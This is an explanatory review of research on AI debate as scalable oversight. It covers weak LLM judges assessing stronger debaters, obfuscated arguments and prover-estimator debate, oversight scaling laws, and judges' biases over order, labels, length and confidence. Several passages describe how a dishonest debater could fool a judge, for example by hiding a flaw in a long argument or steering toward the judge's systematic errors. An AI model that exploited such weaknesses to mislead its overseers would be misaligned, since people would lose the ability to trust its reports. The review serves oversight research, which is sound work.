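On the tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate with this consultant as in open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. Weaker judges were more accurate with the consultant.

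As on the hidden-text tasks, judges in open debate were much more likely to reject a wrong choice but also somewhat less likely to accept a correct one. These two effects can leave average accuracy unchanged. In a hypothetical example, the model chooses correctly 84% of the time. A judge who accepts 95% of its correct choices and rejects 15% of its wrong ones is right 82% of the time. A judge who accepts 88% and rejects 50% is also right 82% of the time, but catches more than three times as many errors.

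The two judges are equally good for someone who only wants answers, but the judge who catches more errors is better for training the model, because the other rewards the model nearly every time its own answer is wrong. Choosing a protocol therefore requires knowing what the verdicts will be used for, not just the judges' average accuracy.

Open debate still forces the second debater to attack correct answers. Elasky and colleagues use a proposer and a critic instead, and the critic may agree with the proposer. The consultant they compare this format with also defends its own answer. Their comparison therefore avoids the handicap of making a model argue for something it thinks false.

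### Programs and puzzles

Elasky and Nakasako made the first attempt and reported in February 2026 that debate did not produce meaningfully better verdicts than consultancy, whether GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

Part of the difficulty in this research came from faulty answer keys. Elasky and colleagues later ran an automated review of BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks, that flagged faults in 646 of them. One task asks for a series with as many entries as there are days in a range, counting both end dates. For 1 to 10 January the length should be ten, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge endorsed them, and the experiment counted this as a judge error. Debates are particularly vulnerable to such faults because the critic gains by pointing out that a correct program will fail a faulty test.

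In their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one from the same family as judge. They scored the judge by macro-F1, on which a judge that approves every answer does badly.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy (points) |
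|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% / 29% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% / 13% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

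Debate helped three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two. The size of the gains is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus is wide, from 6 to 26 points, because there are so few puzzles, and the larger Qwen pair's gain falls to 7.3 points with the shorter judge prompt. The experiment could not reliably detect gains below about three to five points, so the two null results do not rule out a small benefit.

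The "answer only" column matters because it is the closest thing in this experiment to an unaided judge. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no speeches. With the original prompt, debate beats this baseline by 15 to 19 points on the three pairs that benefit. Kenton and colleagues had looked for this kind of gain and mostly not found it.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the three successful pairs, judges accepted a share of wrong answers that was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. When it saw only the answer, it was too quick to reject correct solutions that it could not have found itself. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for right answers, but also by 8.5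 points for wrong ones.

Julian Michael, who led the earlier study with human debaters, questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment on the researchers' post about the work. Macro-F1 favours a judge who approves and rejects answers equally often, even at random. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score lower than debate even if judges were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both.

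The researchers answered with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Judges who approved at random, but as often as the real ones did, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the fourteen. The researchers also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for random guessing. Debate still led by 13 to 14 points on this measure for all three successful pairs, and by 8 to 11 on plain accuracy. This answers the objection well enough, though it also shows that the headline results look larger in macro-F1 than in plain accuracy.

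### A better critic and a judge that checks

In all five pairs, the debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. Two of the pairs gained nothing from debate, so this difference alone does not explain why debate helped the other three.

Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor: how much better the critic sorted right answers from wrong ones than the judge did from the answer alone. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairs. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was ahead by only 0.7 points, so the judge had little to gain from the critic.

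The judge also has to test what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts that ended in correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The successful judges did so in at least 91% of debates. gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges were more inclined to summarise what each side had said.

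Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. In the successful case, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, where a node's subtree is the node together with everything below it. The proposer's program treated the request as impossible only when s was smaller than n. On its own, the judge ran through the supplied examples, made a neat table of checks and approved the program.

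The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The flattest tree has one root, whose subtree contains all n nodes, and n − 1 leaves that count for one each. With three nodes the total is at least five, yet the program would accept a request for a total of three. The judge changed its verdict after checking the bound and the example, which did not require being able to write the program.

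In the failed debate, the program gave the right result for every n from 1 upwards but the wrong one for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The code had no such case and printed 4 for n = 0. The judge then rejected the critic's correct objection with high confidence. A table of checks is therefore poor evidence that a judge checked the code, so measuring how often judges verify claims requires comparing their working with the code itself.

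Critics make mistakes too, mostly by approving bad answers. In one of the group's pilot debates, a proposer answered 300 to a puzzle about 25 students and some candy, which doesn't match the official answer. The critic called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. It had checked the sums but hadn't questioned the proposer's reading of the puzzle.

#### How far to trust the pattern

Elasky and colleagues rightly warn that five pairs can suggest a rule but not establish one. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge stopped checking, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if only one of these problems occurred. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain much of the pattern. The judge and critic in every pair came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

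The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics, bringing the total to five gains for debate over consultancy in eight comparisons. Two of those gains are in mathematics, where the larger Qwen pair rose from 0.535 in consultancy to 0.690 in debate and the gpt-oss pair from 0.682 to 0.746. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw the answer but no speeches, so its apparent gain arose because consultancy had lowered its score. Consultancy lowered all three judges' scores in mathematics, probably because hearing only the proposer's defence made them too willing to agree. Compared with seeing the answer alone, debate in mathematics helped only the larger Qwen pair, by about five points.

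The rewritten post also casts doubt on how much the successful judges check. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it should catch that it does catch) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. Even so, the researchers think their judges are probably, in large part, accepting what the critic says without checking it. The high checking rates don't contradict this, because they come only from debates that ended in a correct verdict.

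Michael's other criticism, which concerns the same weakness, is that the setup is less an adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", a judge with some helpful structure around it, because the critic can agree with the proposer. On the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so an experimenter could have dropped the judge and used the critic's opinion. Oversight needs a judge because the critic might be trying to mislead it, but the critic in this experiment was not. The results show that a weak judge can use good criticism, but not whether it can resist criticism designed to fool it.

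Within those limits, a single criticism was enough. When the researchers removed every speech after the critic's opening, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant brought the larger Qwen judge no significant gain and made the smaller one worse. Later speeches may become more useful when models optimise their answers for the judge's approval. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, accuracy was higher with a rebuttal round than with a critic alone, though the test covered only ten coding questions.

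### How the size of the gap matters

Debate helps a judge less as the judge gets better. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts of the larger Qwen pair to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had written the speeches. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the shorter prompt to 1.9, which was not significant. The debate scores barely changed, but the consultancy scores rose because the stronger judge needed less help to assess an answer. Carro and colleagues likewise found, on science questions, that judges who started with less confidence benefited more from debate.

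At the other extreme, the judge may be too weak to follow or check what it reads, as Gemma7B and Qwen3-4B appear to have been. Debate seems to work best between these extremes, when the judge could not have found the flaw alone but can recognise it once someone points it out.

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied the gap more systematically in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer, the Guard, and the model it oversees, the Houdini, and examine how each one's performance changes with its general capability. In their debate game, two Houdinis argue and the Guard judges. On TruthfulQA, the Guard performed better as it became more capable, while the Houdinis' performance stayed flat as they became more capable. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a specialised overseer might cope with extremely persuasive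 debaters.

The flat line could also mean, less encouragingly, that the Guard was mostly answering from its own knowledge. On TruthfulQA, nothing is hidden from the judge, and Kenton and colleagues found that debaters had little influence on the verdict in such tasks. The experiment also assumes that both debaters argue in earnest, which rules out collusion.

Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. They compared debate with three other games: the deception game mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in Elo rating, but every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate can therefore still fail when the gap is large.

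### When neither side can find the flaw

The critic in the tree-building debate could find the error because the program was short, but a long argument may contain an error that nobody can find. Beth Barnes, who had worked on OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows the argument must be wrong but can't say where.

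*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with prime numbers. A number x is the product of two enormous primes, but Alice claims that it is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false. To win, Bob has to choose a range that does contain a factor, then a smaller range within it that does, and so on down to the factor itself.

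Alice wins even though both debaters can run the test and know that she is lying. In the 2018 debate about counting primes, Bob could always name the half in which Alice's count was wrong, but only because the theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Obfuscation works because real debaters don't. It also appeared unplanned in earlier experiments, so the concern is not only theoretical.

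#### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover–estimator debate, which changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into claims, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns points in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses points if she has it wrong.

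Suppose Alice claims that each of ten ranges contains no factor, but exactly one does, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one claim is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has no better information, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten in the same way, his next error will probably be about one point. Alice can't gain by hiding the flaw, because she would have to know where it is to show that Bob's estimates are unreasonable.

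In the last round the judge answers a simple question directly, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability is from that answer. Bob can't safely lie throughout either, because at some point his estimates will contradict his earlier ones or disagree with the judge. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice gains more when that happens than she lost in earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting by dishonesty, on average, without needing much more computation than she does. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. Each additional claim multiplies that factor by eight, so Alice may offer only a few at a time.

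The guarantee for an honest Alice needs a further condition, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument with a small ρ is robust. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning the conclusion that most studies do requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, ε is 1/4 for each one and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, exactly one of which is wrong, ε is 1/1,000 if each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. The proof still fails for certain, so ρ is at least 1,000.

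If Alice has no stable way to present a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked step by step by a computer, and use prover–estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

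Getting language models to behave as the proof requires can be hard. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

#### How little the judge has to read

An argument can also be too long for the judge to check, even when the honest debater can find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much the judge must read as debate query complexity, the fewest bits of the input and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does.

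The main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down every intermediate value of a computation. Bob either accepts them all or names one that does not follow from the values before it. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the disputed value and the two it depends on. If the computation has s elementary steps, naming one takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a billion steps, Alice writes a billion bits and the judge reads about 33.

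The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and is around 20 for an input of a million bits. If the answer depends on every part of the input, the judge can't read many fewer bits than that, even by choosing them at random.

This striking result reduces only the judge's work. Alice may have to write an immense transcript, and Bob has to find her mistake in it. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power, which does not hold for obfuscated arguments.

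#### A judge who is wrong in the same way every time

Neither theory covers a judge who makes systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that answers any question put to it, and their mathematics treats every answer as correct. A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), uses the same model. The cross-examination theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes in following a fixed procedure that both debaters know.

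Reading everything several times and taking the majority would remove most random slips, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to whether one library function, in the version the program uses, behaves as documented. If the judge always trusts the documentation, the debater defending the faulty program wins whenever the documentation is out of date. Narrowing the dispute does not protect the judge here, because it leads to the question the judge gets wrong. A debater who learned of this weakness could steer every debate towards it.

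Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem what happens when the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters can't inspect. Most experiments with such judges use free-form argument, which these guarantees don't cover. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Language-model judges repeat many of their errors, which is presumably why majority voting helped GPT-4-Turbo so little.

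## Errors caused by order, labels, length and misplaced confidence

Some of a judge's recurring errors have nothing to do with what the debaters argue. A judge can give the same speeches a different verdict if the prompt changes which side it names first or what it calls the sides. A side can gain by writing more. A judge can also be almost certain of a verdict that it would reverse if the two answers swapped places. Most tests of these errors on debates used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, models from 2023. Some errors have shrunk since then, and at least one has changed direction.

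### Three kinds of order

In the lighthouse debate, A opens and B speaks last, and the instruction below the transcript might list the options as "A or B". An experimenter can reverse the order in the instruction without changing the debate. The effects of speaking first and speaking last are harder to separate. If the sides alternate and speak equally often, the side that opens never closes, so a judge that favours B may be favouring the last speech or penalising the first.

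Liu, Liu and He tested for these preferences in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. Con closes about 78% of the debates on debate.org and also wins most of them, so they built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro and Con each opened half of these debates, and each won half the time regardless of which side opened. The table gives their counts and the closing-side percentages calculated from those counts.

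| Test on the balanced set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved to Con / to Pro when the instruction always named Con second, instead of using a random order | 86 / 25 | 54 / 6 |
| Share of verdicts that went to the closing side | 63.6% | 55.0% |
| Debates in which the judge picked whichever side had the label B / the label A | 178 / 59 | 36 / 4 |
| Debates in which the judge picked whichever side had the label -1 / the label 1 | 556 / 33 | 166 / 11 |

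GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred the side that the instruction named second. An earlier study had found that GPT-4 favoured the first, so the direction of this bias can't be assumed for a new model or prompt. Both models also preferred the side that spoke last, though this preference was much weaker in GPT-4. GPT-4 showed the same preferences across 52 of the much longer IQ2 debates.

GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con when the labels and the order in the instruction were shuffled. Liu, Liu and He suggest that GPT-3.5 may tend to agree with whatever the motion states.

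### Labels that carry a meaning

The labels 1 and -1 lowered GPT-3.5's agreement with the audience the most, from 82.0% with A and B to 72.1% on the 1,500 debates in their original proportions. With these labels, it named Con, the side called -1, in 85% of its verdicts, although Con had won only about 60% of the debates. A judge that always named Con would have scored about 60%, so the 72.1% overstates how well GPT-3.5 could tell which side had won.

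GPT-4 got its best score with the labels 1 and -1, but that doesn't show that it judged better, because the score may be partly due to a bias toward Con. On the balanced set, GPT-4 named Con the winner in 60% of its verdicts with these labels, and in half with A and B. In a sample where Con wins 60% of the time, a bias of that size lowers the score little and may even raise it.

The choice of labels changed GPT-4's score by up to 6.5 points. That is more than its 5.3-point lead over the better human annotator when both judged the same 75 debates.

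GPT-3.5 showed little preference between the labels M and N, even though they are also neighbours in the alphabet, so the bias with A and B probably comes from their everyday use in ranking things. Neutral labels reduce this bias, but they don't stop a judge from misreading the question, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in many debates when told to name the loser.

### Longer speeches and excessive confidence

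While trying to improve their debaters, Khan and colleagues found that having a model revise its speech after criticism raised its win rate but also made the speech longer, so they could not tell whether the better content or the extra length was responsible. To test the effect of length, they had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran the resulting six debaters against each other on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debaters with longer speeches earned higher Elo ratings.

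Judges reportedly favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, a tendency called verbosity bias. The ratings alone don't prove this, since a 300-word speech has room for more evidence than a shorter one, as well as more padding. But they do show that a win rate means little if one side may write three times as much as the other.

Clearer instructions largely stopped the judges from trusting unverified quotations, but a judge's confidence is harder to correct.

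A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. One common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%), then gives 40 with 65% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

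Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from its token probabilities and compared it with the model's accuracy on the transcripts their human judges had read. The model was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, while people judging debates were underconfident.

When the model reversed its verdict after the two answers changed places, its confidence was lower on average, but in 25% of cases (probably meaning a quarter of the reversals) it was still more than 98% confident. The researchers had expected it to be close to 50% confident after any reversal. In those high-confidence cases, the model's confidence doesn't reveal that its verdict depends on the order of the answers.

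### What swapping the answers repairs

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge every debate twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. Suppose a judge does this for 100 debates. In 70 of them the verdict holds, and 55 of those verdicts are right. In the other 30 the verdict flips, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Average accuracy over the 200 verdicts is

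(2 × 55 + 30) / 200 = 70%.

If each debate had been judged in only one order, the same judge could have scored anywhere from 55% to 85%, depending on how often that order favoured the correct answer in the 30 unstable debates. Averaging the two orders removes this luck from the score, but the experimenter still has no usable verdict in those 30 debates and a wrong one in 15 others.

The measured accuracy also depends on how the experimenter counts the 30 flips. Leaving them out gives 55/70, or 79%, on a smaller and probably easier set of debates. Counting each as a tie, with no credit, gives 55%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that recording a tie whenever the two orders disagreed lowered every tested model's score by 3 to 13 points on adversarial pairs of answers, because it discarded correct verdicts.

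When swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders can settle some cases. If the judge gives answer A a 99% chance in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 69.5% and A wins. But if it gives A 98% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50%, and the second reading has shown only that the judge can't reliably pick a winner.

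The number of flips measures how unstable the verdicts are, and their direction shows whether the judge favors one position. If all 30 flips in the example go to the answer listed first, that position wins 130 of the 200 verdicts, or 65%. If 15 go to each position, each wins half the verdicts, so a measure of overall lean shows no bias even though the verdicts are just as unstable.

Repeating an identical prompt is no substitute for swapping the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair of answers again in the same order. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they tested, so its consistency came from repeatedly favoring a position.

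#### Errors that survive the swap

Swapping the answer options does not change the transcript. In the lighthouse debate, the experimenter can exchange the labels A and B and reverse their order in the instruction, but the debater who calls the logbook entry a confession still speaks last. A judge that always sides with the last speaker will pick that debater's answer before and after the swap.

A judge that always picks the side that spoke last would keep all of its verdicts after the swap, but if the correct side spoke last in half of the debates, only 50% of those verdicts would be right. A judge that always picks the longer text would also pass this test, so the swap can make both kinds of error look like settled opinions.

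### Simultaneous turns

Experimenters have to change the debate itself to deal with a preference for the last speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared simultaneous turns, which Khan and colleagues had used, with a sequential format. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In each round of the sequential format, the second debater reads the first one's speech before writing its own, so it also has the last word.

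Four models debated one another in sequential debates, 290 per pair. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more than half the time. The exception was o3, by far the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but there are at least two other possible causes. The second debater has one more chance to rebut its opponent, so it may have earned some of its wins. It may also have had the easier side. Before choosing its answer, the first debater read about a fictional judge designed to disagree with the debater's own opinion. It often switched to the answer that such a judge would like, leaving its original choice to the opponent. The real judge was not told to hold the fictional judge's opinions, and the same study found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. If the four models mostly shared their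 opinions, the second debater often defended the answer that both debaters found easier to argue for.

Simultaneous turns remove the extra rebuttal. They also allow a more thorough swap, because speeches from the same round don't answer each other and the experimenter can print either one first. The same swap in a sequential debate would put replies before the speeches they answer. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technological claims using simultaneous turns of at most 100 words, and reversed the printed order in each round.

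Simultaneous turns without the swap don't remove a judge's preference for the final text, because one speech still has to come last on the page. Both debaters can also save a new claim for the last round, when nobody can answer it. The format doesn't suit a proposer and critic either, since the critic has to read the proposer's answer before assessing it.

### Word limits and refused verdicts

Word limits reduce the advantage of length, but the speeches can still differ in length. The range that Khan and colleagues accepted allowed one side to write 450 words over three rounds and the other 210. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the requested length, but Claude 2.1 varied more and sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. In a debate between the two, a loose limit could favour whichever model writes more than requested.

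Giving both sides the same strict length limit may favour the one with the simpler story, because a false claim can take one sentence to make and several to refute. A limit also doesn't stop debaters from filling their space with padding instead of evidence.

Another remedy is to accept only confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts on debates with confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Discarding less confident verdicts worked less well for GPT-4-Turbo, especially in consultancy, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

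Overconfidence alone would not cause this failure, because refusal depends on wrong verdicts coming with lower confidence than right ones. A judge that reported 99.9% confidence whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong would be badly calibrated, but refusing to decide below 99% confidence would still remove every error.

Accepting only confident verdicts can leave many questions unanswered, even when it improves accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, keeping only human verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The discarded cases are also likely to include many of the hard ones, for which the experimenter most needed a judge.

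### Order bias in newer judges

Most of the recent measurements come from judges that compare two answers to a question, which is a simpler task than judging a debate. On that task, the order of the answers now affects the best models much less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and compared how often the verdict changed with how often it changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. For the two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the prompt did. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the largest difference was 6 per 100.

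Naming the two answers after a famous model and a weak one in the prompt also had little effect on the same five models. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to the label experiments on debate.org, though a model's name is a different kind of cue from 1 and -1.

Norman and colleagues found more variation among models released up to early 2026. They measured how far the first-listed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made some judges worse than in normal use.

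Order still matters when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a hard test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by having one model write six answers to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judges they tested, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these cases. Having judges write their own criteria before comparing the answers reduced the inconsistency by about 16%.

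Results on summaries are worse. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs and could not call a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts from GPT-OSS-120b, the most stable judge, and 53% from DeepSeek-V3.1.

A judge's bias on one task is also a poor guide to its bias on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) identifies 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. On the chat answers that Norman and colleagues used, the same model's overall lean was small, at 0.041.

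Debates between two copies of one model probably resemble the hard cases. Both sides have the same skills, including writing, and the experimenter has often given one of them the most tempting wrong answer to defend. The figure of 6 in 100 comes from pairs in which one answer was known to be better, so it may be too optimistic for such debates.

The debate tests with a clear result on closing speakers used older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The somewhat newer judges in the study by de Wynter and Yuan also favoured the second player, but they may have done so only because they favoured text written by models. The improvement in comparing answers doesn't show that current judges have stopped favouring the last speaker, because swapping the order of two separate answers doesn't test the effect of having the last word in a debate.

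*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank all the arguments in a debate and compared the results with a formal ranking based on how the arguments support and attack each other. With plain instructions, the models' performance varied with an argument's position in the debate. Worked examples that included reasoning reduced the variation.

#### Faster judges, older errors

Order bias has reappeared in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that is fast and cheap to run because it gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models. All eight had a position bias despite a prompt instruction to ignore the order, and in one model the bias was as large as 24 verdicts in 100.

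Several of these models are adapted from ordinary language models, so the cause could be the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation, and the experiment can't separate these. A judge that is nearly free of order bias when it writes an explanation may not be when it answers immediately, which suggests caution about taking a debate judge's verdict directly from its probabilities. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels the bias but requires judging each debate twice.

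### Length, tone and confidence in newer judges

LLM judges' old preference for longer answers has weakened in several tests and reversed in one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, with a maximum of 0.010 across 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalized them. Padding the better answer changed these five judges' verdicts at least 5 times in 100 beyond chance, which was enough to count as bias.

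Penalising padding is partly good judgement, because padding can make an answer less clear, but it is an error when the padded answer is still the better one. A debater with the right answer may now lose because it is wordy, whereas wordiness would once have helped it.

Recent results on length bias are mixed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which uses spoken conversations, measured a length bias of +17.3% in LLM judges and +12.9% in people. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, models with plain instructions ranked long arguments less accurately than short ones. This drop in accuracy is a different problem from favoring long arguments, but a word limit would help with both.

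Judges remain sensitive to tone. Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The five judges from 2026 reacted to these rewrites at least as strongly as the two from 2024. They also stopped preferring the better answer when it included an invented citation. GPT-4-Turbo believed unverified quotations too readily, whereas these judges may be too quick to reject an answer because of one bad reference. Part of the reaction could be reasonable, though, because some of the citations were implausible and the emotional rewrites may have been less clear.

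People can be swayed in similar ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found this by adding devices such as padding and jargon to one side of a debate.

Misplaced confidence shows less sign of improving. Norman and colleagues could not measure calibration because most providers don't reveal the necessary probabilities. The typed decision models do reveal them, and their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 on pairs of answers to everyday questions. The worst-calibrated model gave its choices an average probability of 90% but was right only 67% of the time.

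The models' confidence still helped to identify verdicts that were easily reversed. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer, however, reversed even confident verdicts.

Carro and colleagues recorded the stated confidence of debate judges in panels of three, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Among judges outvoted by the other two, those with the correct answer gave an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100 and those with the wrong answer gave 78.7, so a confidence threshold could hardly separate the two groups. However, the researchers had instructed some judges to start from a false belief, and the high confidence of those with the wrong answer may partly come from following that instruction.

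## Human and LLM judges on the same factual disputes

Most people have some opinion about vaccines or nuclear fusion before they read a debate about them. An LLM judge has something similar, because its training texts covered both subjects. Scores on these disputes therefore reflect the judges' prior knowledge and beliefs as well as how they weighed the arguments. Debates about stories that the judge can't read mostly avoid this problem. In those run by Khan and colleagues, people chose the correct answer 88% of the time and models 76%. On questions about the real world, models often score higher than people.

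### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 survey respondents: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing web pages from a pool that included misinformation, and the judge could question them after each round.

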